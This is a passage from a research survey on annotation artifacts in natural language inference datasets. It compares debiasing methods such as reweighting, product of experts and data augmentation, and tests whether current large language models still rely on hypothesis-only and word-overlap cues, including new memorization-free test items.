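| Adversarial, guidance and dynamic weights | 66.5% | 79.4% | 58.8% |
| Pattern removal, λ = 0.6 | 67.5% | 80.9% | 59.7% |

The discriminator alone made almost no difference to hard accuracy. The full version was slightly worse than pattern removal on all three measures, though *HypoNLI* obscures this by comparing it with removal at λ = 0.8, where hard accuracy was only 53.6%. On SNLI, however, the full version raised hard accuracy from 58.9% to 67.3%, compared with 61.5% for the best removal threshold. Easy accuracy fell from 97.2% to 78.2%.

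Belinkov and colleagues tested generalization more directly by training InferSent on SNLI and evaluating it on 12 other test sets. Adversarial training improved nine scores, mostly by less than 2 points, including 1.4 and 1.7 points on MultiNLI's matched and mismatched sets. But accuracy fell by 1.8 points on SNLI's classifier-detected hard set, the test closest to the method's purpose, and by 4.2 points with stronger settings. The researchers also chose the settings for each test set using its own development data, so the tuning drew on the same datasets the method was supposed to generalize to.

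They tried a variant that pairs hypotheses with random premises and trains the model not to predict the label from such pairs. It improved only five scores, though some gains were very large. Four of the five look less impressive when compared with the majority-class baselines that Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reported for the same datasets.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Random-premise method | Most common label |
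|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| SPR | 52.5% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Add-one RTE | 66.2% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| FN+ | 50.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% |

None of these scores is meaningfully above the score for always giving the same answer. The method most likely pushed the model toward one label, which happened to be the common one.

### Reweighting and the product of experts

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes two other methods that don't change the model's design, so they also work with BERT. Both begin with a cue-only model, a classifier deliberately limited to using the cue.

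Reweighting makes an item count less in training if the cue-only model can already solve it. If b is the probability that the cue-only model gives the correct label, the item's weight is:

w = 1 − b

The product of experts instead combines the two models' predictions during training. Let **b** be the cue-only model's probabilities for the three labels and **p** those of the main model. The combined prediction is:

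p̂ = softmax(log **p** + log **b**)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training updates only the main model to reduce the error of p̂. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the other model.

Suppose the input contains "There are no", and the cue-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction matches the cue-only model's.

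| Correct label | Weight under reweighting | Combined probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Entailment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the correct label is contradiction, the combined prediction is already nearly right, so the main model has little to learn. When the correct label is entailment, the main model must outweigh the cue. Even if it gives entailment a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels, the combined probability of entailment rises only to about 0.67. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue suggests the wrong label, as it does under reweighting.

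Reweighting doesn't fully cancel a cue when there are three labels. If the probabilities in the example are accurate, 100 such items include 90 contradictions, 5 entailments and 5 neutral pairs. Their total weights are 9.0, 4.75 and 4.75, so the contradictions' share falls from 90% to 49%, which is still more than an equal third.

The product has a cleaner justification. If the cue and the rest of the item are independent once the label is known, then:

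p(y | item) ∝ p(y | cue) × p(y | rest) / p(y)

When the labels are equally common, p(y) drops out. The cue-only model supplies the first factor, so the main model should learn the second.

Clark and colleagues tested where these methods fail by adding artificial tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the tokens were random.

| Training method | Token usually names the label | Token usually names a wrong label | A second token shows when the first is reliable |
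|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Product with a learned cue weight | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did little against a token that only ruled out one label, because the cue-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every item, which made the weights nearly equal. The ordinary product did worse when a second token indicated whether the cue was reliable, because this breaks the independence assumption. Training the model to adjust how much it relied on the cue for each item solved most of that problem.

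With real data, Clark and colleagues targeted word overlap. Their cue-only model used features such as whether the hypothesis appears as an unbroken string of words in the premise, which is one of the heuristics HANS tests. Reweighting raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 69.2%, and the product method raised it to 67.9%. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data fell by about 1 point. The researchers noticed large differences between training runs and point out that both methods effectively shrink the training data.

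### Defending against several cues at once

In their 2020 benchmark, Liu and colleagues applied both methods to BERT-base with three cue-only models. One was a RoBERTa model trained only on hypotheses, one used Clark and colleagues' overlap features, and one used sentence lengths. In the table, "surface-pattern" is the hard set from MultiNLI and "classifier" is the hard set from SNLI. The last column is the average score on RTE, SICK, SciTail and a diagnostic NLI set, none of which targets these cues.

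| Target and method | Surface-pattern | Classifier | HANS | All mismatched items | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 73.9% | 72.2% | 63.8% | 83.5% | 58.0 |
| Hypothesis cues, reweighting | 74.7% | 72.6% | 65.7% | 84.3% | 57.5 |
| Hypothesis cues, product | 73.0% | 71.8% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 56.7 |
| Word overlap, reweighting | 70.6% | 70.9% | 69.2% | 84.2% | 56.8 |
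| Word overlap, product | 70.1% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 82.8% | 56.6 |
| Sentence length, reweighting | 75.2% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 80.3% | 57.9 |
| Sentence length, product | 73.3% | 72.3% | 59.5% | 80.9% | 57.5 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 71.7% | 71.9% | 54.6% | 84.0% | 57.1 |
| All three, one product | 70.4% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 81.2% | 55.9 |
| All three, separate models combined | 73.9% | 72.6% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 58.1 |

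Reweighting against hypothesis cues raised the surface-pattern score by 0.8 points, or three items, well within sampling error. The highest score on that set came from a method aimed at sentence length. Liu and colleagues conclude that each method helps on the tests for its own cue. Methods aimed at word overlap did help on HANS, but the product aimed at hypothesis cues slightly lowered the scores on both hard sets.

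No single method raised the average on the four other datasets. A single model with all three defenses got lower scores than an ordinarily trained model on most measures. Combining the predictions of three separately reweighted models worked best, with a gain of 8.7 points on HANS and no real losses. But combining models can improve accuracy by itself, and the benchmark doesn't include a combination of three ordinary BERT models for comparison.

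Moosavi and colleagues found a clearer benefit. A product of experts aimed at hypothesis cues raised BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI's classifier-detected hard set from 75.3% to 77.8%, averaged over five training runs. The standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. However, their hard set came from MultiNLI, as did the training data, while the benchmark's came from SNLI. The method may therefore have weakened cues specific to MultiNLI without making the model less reliant on cues in general.

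Accuracy on the negation stress test stayed at about 55%, but that test mostly measures the effect of reduced word overlap. The product aimed at word overlap again lowered accuracy elsewhere, this time to 73.2% on the classifier-detected hard set.

### Adding data instead of discounting it

Researchers can also dilute the cues by adding new examples. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of doubling MultiNLI's training data and retrained BERT-base. Before retraining, the model scored 73.9% on the surface-pattern set and 63.8% on HANS.

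| Added data | Correct labels in a human check | Surface-pattern | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 84.0% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 82.0% | 72.0% | 62.4% |
| Words replaced by a language model | 88.1% | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| Hypotheses translated into German and back | 92.9% | 74.6% | 66.5% |

Translation produced the cleanest labels and the only gain on the surface-pattern set, again of about three items. Rewording a hypothesis can break up a fixed phrase, but it usually leaves a negative sentence negative. Swapping raised accuracy by 4.2 points on a test made of swapped pairs, as one would expect after training on that format.

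Moosavi and colleagues kept the number of items the same but added a short outline to each training sentence, marking its verbs and who did what to whom. With MultiNLI as the training data, BERT's average accuracy rose on every test, and on the classifier-detected hard set it went from 75.3% to 75.9%. RoBERTa didn't benefit, and its score on that set went from 80.6% to 80.3%. So a method that works on one model may be unnecessary for a better one. On SWAG, the outlines raised BERT's accuracy by 8 to 19 points on the items with a near copy of the first sentence, but lowered it from 81.1% to 79.1% on the ordinary items.

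Merging datasets brought larger improvements, but mainly on tests related to the added data. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-base.

| Training data | Surface-pattern | SNLI classifier hard set | HANS | Adversarial NLI | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 80.9% | 76.6% | 72.0% | 29.4% | 62.0 |
| MultiNLI and SNLI | 80.1% | 82.8% | 73.3% | 28.3% | 61.7 |
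| Both, plus Diverse NLI | 79.8% | 82.7% | 75.1% | 30.3% | 61.8 |
| All of these, plus Adversarial NLI | 81.7% | 82.6% | 77.0% | 49.2% | 63.4 |

Adding SNLI raised accuracy on SNLI's hard set by 6 points, and adding Adversarial NLI raised accuracy on that dataset's test data by 19 points. The average on the four other datasets rose by 1.4 points, more than any debiasing method achieved with BERT. The surface-pattern score changed little. Giving smaller datasets more weight raised it to 82.5%, and weighting datasets by how well models trained on them performed lowered it to 79.5%, a difference of only 11 items.

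### Newer methods and outside data

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI. Product-of-experts training lowered accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model's answers fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. Mathew interprets this as less reliance on cues with almost no loss of accuracy.

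Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting. It doesn't multiply the two models' probabilities, but gives each item a weight that decreases with the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its favorite label:

w = 1 / (confidence^λ + ε)

Here λ controls the strength of the effect and ε is a small constant. Unlike 1 − b, the weight does not depend on whether the hypothesis-only model's favored label is correct. If that model is equally confident about a contradiction and an entailment that both contain "nobody", the two examples lose the same amount of weight, so the word remains as strong a cue as before among such items.

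The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right, so the ideal agreement equals the hypothesis-only accuracy, not zero. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. The higher figure can't apply to the same test items, because a model that is wrong on only 10.9% of them would agree with a 57.7% accurate model on at least 46.8%, and the reported agreement is 45.0%. The lower figure is possible, but it implies that the hypothesis-only model is unusually weak at detecting cues. For comparison, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% accuracy for ELECTRA-small trained on SNLI hypotheses.

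Mathew's other tests provide little evidence of generalization. On 150 SNLI items with negation and high word overlap, the new method scored 82.7% and ordinary training scored 78.9%, a difference of about six answers. The remaining gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points are on tests that Mathew built. The chart supporting the choice of λ = 1.5 is labeled "simulated", and Mathew leaves MultiNLI for future work.

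Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) provide a much better check in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, because they tuned their methods without outside data. They also compiled results for nine earlier methods, including some by members of their own team, that were trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI. The changes in mismatched accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.7. A product of experts lost 0.5 points. Belinkov and colleagues' adversarial method had the largest gain, but it was tuned on MultiNLI development data. Even testing on MultiNLI after training on SNLI is a lenient test of cue reliance, because the two datasets share many cues.

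Their own experiments started from large language models that users can fine-tune only through a company's interface. This rules out changes to the training procedure, so they changed the data. From a training set of 10,000 SNLI items, they replaced up to 500 items per label in various ways, including these three:

- Uncertain items are other SNLI pairs on which the fine-tuned model spread its probability most evenly over the labels.
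- Simple synthetic items are short pairs that the language model wrote about many subjects.
- Complex synthetic items have a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depends on several parts of it.

They tested the models on 11 outside test sets, which they divided into a harder and an easier group. The harder group includes Adversarial NLI and WANLI, and the easier one includes MultiNLI and SciTail.

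| Model and training | SNLI | Harder outside sets | Easier outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| With uncertain items | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| With simple synthetic items | 92.5% | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| With complex synthetic items | 92.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
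| Fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| With complex synthetic items | 92.6% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

These gains also appear on data not used for tuning. Replacing items at random had no benefit, so the choice of items mattered. The gain from uncertain items was significant with 20 training runs but not with five. However, the best methods recovered only about a quarter of the performance each model had lost on the harder sets through fine-tuning. The experiments also don't measure cue use directly, so the improvement may have come from more varied or difficult examples rather than from less reliance on cues.

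Training methods that favor hard examples can also favor mislabeled ones. Stacey and colleagues added items that the fine-tuned model had misclassified, but accuracy on the harder sets didn't improve. They checked 50 of those items by hand and judged 54% of the labels wrong, compared with 24% for uncertain items and 4% for ordinary SNLI data. Weighting by 1 − b has a similar problem, because a mislabeled item often looks like an exception to a cue and gets a high weight.

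On the harder sets, both language models did best with no SNLI training. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggested in 2022 that researchers might avoid annotation artifacts by giving up large-scale fine-tuning, though they warned that models could still absorb misleading correlations from pretraining or from a few examples. Ignatev and colleagues tried a version of this by generating an image from the premise and comparing it with the hypothesis, without any NLI training. When they made the premises uninformative, they found a hypothesis-side bias of 23.3 points in a fine-tuned RoBERTa and no strong bias in the image-based systems. The version that answered questions about the image still relied somewhat on wording. It tended to choose "neutral" when a hypothesis mentioned an intention, such as "trying to escape", because a picture can't show one.

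## Do current large language models still use these cues?

Large language models have learned MultiNLI's associations between wording and labels, and they rely on them when researchers delete the words that an inference depends on. When the sentences are complete, recent models label most new items correctly even without the best-known cues. These results are harder to interpret because MultiNLI has been on the web for years, so models may have memorized the test items during pretraining.

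### Scores on the hard sets

Prompted language models have scored about as well on the 371 surface-pattern items as fine-tuned models did in 2020. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) put eight labeled SNLI examples in the prompt before the test item. They also tried a longer prompt in which the model writes an argument for each of the three labels before choosing one.

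| Model | SNLI | Surface-pattern hard set | Hard set, three arguments | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 77.9% | 83.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8% | 80.7% | 80.3% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.5% | 71.6% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 59.6% | 62.7% | 68.7% | 74.7% | 66.0% |

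Fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 80.9% on the same hard set. The margin of error is about 4 points, so there is no clear difference between RoBERTa and the two best language models with the short prompt. Honda and Oka didn't test the easy items or the full mismatched set, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy can't be calculated from their results. All five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

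The three arguments raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's hard score by nearly 11 points and GPT-4o's by 6, so some of the errors under the short prompt were not due to a lack of ability. But the longer prompt lowered SNLI accuracy for four of the five models, by as much as 7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debiasing often lowers accuracy on standard test sets too.

Earlier language models did much worse. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 51.2% on the surface-pattern set for GPT-3.5 and 23.0% for Mistral 7B, also with eight examples. GPT-4o scores 27 points higher than GPT-3.5 on this set, but also 19 points higher on SNLI, so much of the progress is probably general. When the examples came with short explanations of their labels, GPT-3.5 reached 75.5%. On the datasets shown in the paper, attaching the explanations to the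 wrong examples made it less accurate than giving no explanations, so the extra text alone doesn't account for the gain.

### Deleting the words that carry the inference

Another way to look for cues is to delete information that a person would need and measure how much accuracy remains. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) removed every noun from MultiNLI's matched development data, so "The third plant was a different type from the first two" became "The third was a different from the first two." BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%.

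Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment in November 2026 with eight language models. Four were open models that they ran themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3, a model with public pretraining data. The other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, ran on a cloud service. The main edits were:

- deleting all nouns from both sentences
- shuffling the words within each sentence
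- keeping only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not", "because" and "some"
- removing the premise

Models start from different accuracies, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (s_edited − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s is accuracy and c is chance accuracy, which is one third with three labels. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% without nouns, so R is about 72. A model that falls to chance has an R of 0.

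Edited text also pushes many language models toward a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items, up from 52%. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the score a model assigns to each answer word, subtracted that word's average score over all items with the same edit, and chose the highest result. Suppose "neutral" averages −0.2 and "entailment" averages −2.0, and on one item they score −0.5 and −1.0. The model would answer "neutral", but "entailment" is 1.0 above its average and "neutral" is 0.3 below, so the corrected answer is "entailment". The correction raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R without nouns from 22 to 49.

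In the table, the first number in each cell is R for MultiNLI and the second is the average R for the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

| Model | No nouns | Shuffled words | Only nouns and verbs | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 46 / 15 | 34 / 17 | 27 / 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 52 / 2 | 38 / 8 | 39 / 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 52 / 2 | 33 / 13 | 32 / 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 32 / 18 | 30 / 23 | 17 / 32 |
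| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 46 / 26 | 31 / 25 | 26 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 42 / 21 | 37 / 23 | 29 / 33 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 23 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 / 38 | – | – | – |

Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 return no answer scores, so their figures are uncorrected. When nouns are removed, every system that answers directly, including the fine-tuned RoBERTa models, keeps 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Model size matters little, since the two OLMo models keep nearly the same share on MultiNLI.

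Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, keeps about as much of its performance on one dataset as on the other. Results from one model on 400 items per task can't establish that reasoning removes the contrast between the datasets.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast to MultiNLI's cues. Adversarial NLI may also depend more on exact facts. When numbers are deleted, the four open models keep 96% to 98% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 65% to 71% on Adversarial NLI. Numbers are not among the known cues, so this difference suggests that the two datasets require different kinds of inference, and nouns may simply matter more in Adversarial NLI.

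### Memorized items or familiar cues

A model that had memorized MultiNLI might recognize an item even without its nouns. OLMo's pretraining data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search the data of the previous version, OLMo 2, for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset. The pretraining data thus contain much of Adversarial NLI's source text but few complete items from either benchmark. The models are less robust on Adversarial NLI, even though more of its premises appear in the data.

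They also compared items whose premise appears in the pretraining data with items whose premise does not. Across four models, four datasets and five edits, 7 of the 80 differences had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about four, and some of the seven were positive while others were negative.

Asking a model to fill in a missing word was a less informative test of memorization. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of the hidden words in the sentence-pair tasks, but the word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could have copied it. When the word appeared nowhere else, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and no benchmark stood out.

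He and colleagues had earlier given their models the first part of each test item and asked for the rest. The models reproduced fewer than 0.001% of the items exactly. Neither this check nor the 13-word search can detect a paraphrased copy, and the training data of the hosted models are unknown.

If the models rely on cues, the edits should reduce accuracy less on items with a helpful cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MultiNLI. They called the items it labeled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and when words were shuffled, it lost 10.2 points less. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B had smaller differences in the same direction. When only nouns and verbs remained, all three models lost more on easy items than on hard ones, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

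OLMo 3 32B also scored 6.2 points higher on easy intact items (93.6%) than on hard intact items (87.4%).

The hosted models did not show this pattern on MultiNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a reliable difference between easy and hard items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. These models may use cues that the classifier misses, such as word overlap, or they may have memorized some of MultiNLI. Smaller samples also made their differences harder to detect.

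### New items with and without the cues

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. In the MultiNLI style, they followed that dataset's instructions and saw real MultiNLI pairs as examples. In the other style, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched the intended one. This left 168 items in the MultiNLI style and 148 in the other. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from different versions of the same article.

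The table gives accuracy on intact items and R for the edited ones. In each cell, the MultiNLI-style result comes first.

| Model | Intact items | R, no nouns | R, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% / 97.3% | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% / 98.0% | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% / 94.6% | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% / 98.0% | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
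| GPT-4o | 98.2% / 94.6% | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% / 96.6% | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% / 93.2% | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% / 93.9% | 50 / 42 | – |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 15 points for any one model, and only Qwen and the two OLMo models clearly exceed it individually. The agreement among the eight is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same items.

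A comparison within the MultiNLI-style items gives firmer evidence. With nouns removed, models lost 11 to 28 fewer points on items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly than on the others. The difference was significant for seven of the eight models, including the hosted models that had shown no such effect on MultiNLI itself. Since the models could not have memorized these items, they must have learned something general about how people, or language models, write hypotheses to fit a label.

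When only nouns and verbs remain, the order reverses in all seven models tested. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that function words carried the cues. But deleting "not" also changes a sentence's meaning. "The museum did not open" becomes "museum open", so a model that reads it correctly should give a different answer. Negation words appear in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. If a third of the items are contradictions, about 13% of all MultiNLI-style items are contradictions with negation words. Getting all of those wrong would lower R by about 20 points, and the observed reversals range from 12 to 26 points. The changed meaning could therefore explain much of the reversal, even in a model that took no shortcuts. This objection doesn't apply to the test without nouns, which leaves "not" in place.

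A model that guesses from the remaining words when others are removed may still use the full text when it is there. A person who had to label "The third was a different from the first two" would also use whatever hints were left. On intact cue-free items, the models scored between 93% and 98%, only 1 to 5 points lower than on the MultiNLI-style ones, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the usual cues.

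Those high scores come from easy material, though. The researchers discarded any item on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label, which removes many difficult cases. Most items were checked by only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two sets differ in more than their cues.

### Several cues pointing the same way

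Recent models still respond to similarity between the premise and the hypothesis. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, gave GPT-5.1 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with very similar sentences and 3,000 with very dissimilar ones. Each set had equal numbers of the three labels. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of the similar pairs and 24.7% of the dissimilar ones.

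Sun and colleagues then built items in which several cues all suggest entailment: high word overlap, high similarity, a short hypothesis, a word such as "might", and a man in a mostly male occupation. The table gives the models' accuracy when they answer directly and when they reason first.

| Model | Three cues, direct | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, direct | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
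| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that simple cues still mislead these models when they occur together and that reasoning is not an efficient remedy, but the gold labels allow another explanation. In the neutral items, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex the constable, and the hypothesis says that "he" might do what the premise describes. The label is neutral only because the person could be a woman.

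Many readers would assume that "he" is Alex, just as SNLI's annotators assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Neutral items make up a third of the set, so a model that always read the pronoun this way and got everything else right would score 67%, more than any of these models scored on the five-cue items. The drop from three cues to five may also come from the occupation cue rather than the number of cues, because that cue appears in every five-cue item but, with three cues drawn at random from five, in only about 60% of the three-cue items. A more convincing test would use neutral items whose label doesn't depend on who a pronoun refers to.

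HANS is less ambiguous. Sun and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B, without examples, scored 76.2% on HANS and 86.3% on MultiNLI. Its HANS score is lower than the 80.0% fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored in the 2020 benchmark, although GPT-4o scored higher, at 88.1%. These scores are averages over entailed and non-entailed items, so they don't show how often the models wrongly answered "entailment".

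Word overlap also distorts the models' internal representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shares most of its words but means something else. Models often placed the high-overlap sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase, even in their later layers. Further training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. The study measured distances between representations, not NLI answers, so it suggests a possible source of the overlap shortcut but doesn't show that the models use the shortcut.

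### Hypotheses written by language models

Cheap data generated by language models could bring more of these cues into future training and test sets. Proebsting and Poliak had three language models write hypotheses by following SNLI's instructions. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the generated data, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. The cues in the generated data are also simpler. A basic classifier with only ten words as input labeled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

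Some of these words came from the prompt. For example, "There" begins a sample entailment in SNLI's instructions, and 99% of the Mistral hypotheses that contain it are entailments. Other patterns were specific to each model. GPT-4 repeatedly mentioned swimming pools, and Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times.

A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote for the same captions, higher than on SNLI's own test data. Copying from SNLI is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4's hypotheses share few words with the human ones. GPT-4 apparently follows many of the same strategies as human workers, but more consistently.

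Incorrect labels don't explain the result either. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. A dataset can therefore pass a label check even when nearly all of its labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

Better instructions help reduce these cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MultiNLI, scored 65.5% on the new MultiNLI-style items but 41.9% on the cue-free ones. This is only a partial test, because a classifier trained on MultiNLI can't detect new cues, such as GPT-4's habit of mentioning swimming pools. Training the classifier on other cue-free items would be a stricter test, but it would require far more than 148 of them.

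Stacey and colleagues found that generated NLI examples are also often too simple. Removing cues from a dataset of such examples would not make it a demanding test.

### Answering from what the model already knows

A language model can also ignore the premise and rely on what it learned in training about the hypothesis. If it learned that a director made a certain film, it may label that claim an entailment even when the premise doesn't establish it. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on word counts would not reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut doesn't depend on particular wording.

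Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the questions scored 64.5% on the test sets, just below the 64.9% for always giving the most common answer. By the usual standard, the questions therefore contain no cues. Yet five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premise. Performance here means how well the models rank the possible answers, which avoids the problem of a model preferring one answer. The most likely explanation is that the models had already learned the biomedical facts.

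When the premise is deleted, GPT-4o keeps 37% of its above-chance performance on Adversarial NLI but only 26% on MultiNLI. Muse Glimmer 30B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also keep more on Adversarial NLI, even though it was supposed to have weaker cues. Knowledge may also explain this result, because many Adversarial NLI hypotheses concern people and works described on Wikipedia, and a model may know whether those hypotheses are true. This is an inference from the scores, since nobody sorted the items by whether the models knew the facts.

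More reasoning does not always prevent errors. Honda and Oka examined 100 Adversarial NLI items and found seven that GPT-4o got right with a single explanation but wrong after arguing for each of the three labels. In three of these, it used encyclopedic knowledge that went beyond the premise. GPT-4o was still more accurate overall with the longer prompt.

Prior knowledge helps a biomedical question-answering system, but in NLI it is most harmful when the premise contradicts or fails to support something that is generally true.

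### Moving a cue while the error stays put

Researchers now use the same methods to check models that judge other models. When an AI agent fails at a long task, developers may ask a language model, called a judge, to read the log and identify the step that caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines whether a high score on benchmarks for such judges means that the judge compared the faulty step with the rest of the log, much as an NLI model should compare the hypothesis with the premise.

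One benchmark creates failures by giving an agent a misleading instruction at a single step and then letting it continue. In a set of 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, this left an accidental cue, because the faulty step is the last one with any written reasoning in 310 of them. A simple classifier that reads one step at a time, like a hypothesis-only model, finds the faulty step in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1 finds it in 58.8%.

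Xu and Gao moved the cue by adding plausible text about the task where the reasoning after the error was missing. They did not change the faulty step or its label.

| Judge | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the benchmark (two runs) | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the benchmark (two runs) | −97.7 and −99.0 |

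The fine-tuned judges had scored at least 99.7% on the original logs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, so they would have led a leaderboard by a wide margin. The added text itself does some harm, since it lowered the one-step classifier's score by 9.0 points even though that classifier's input doesn't show where the reasoning stops. But this explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

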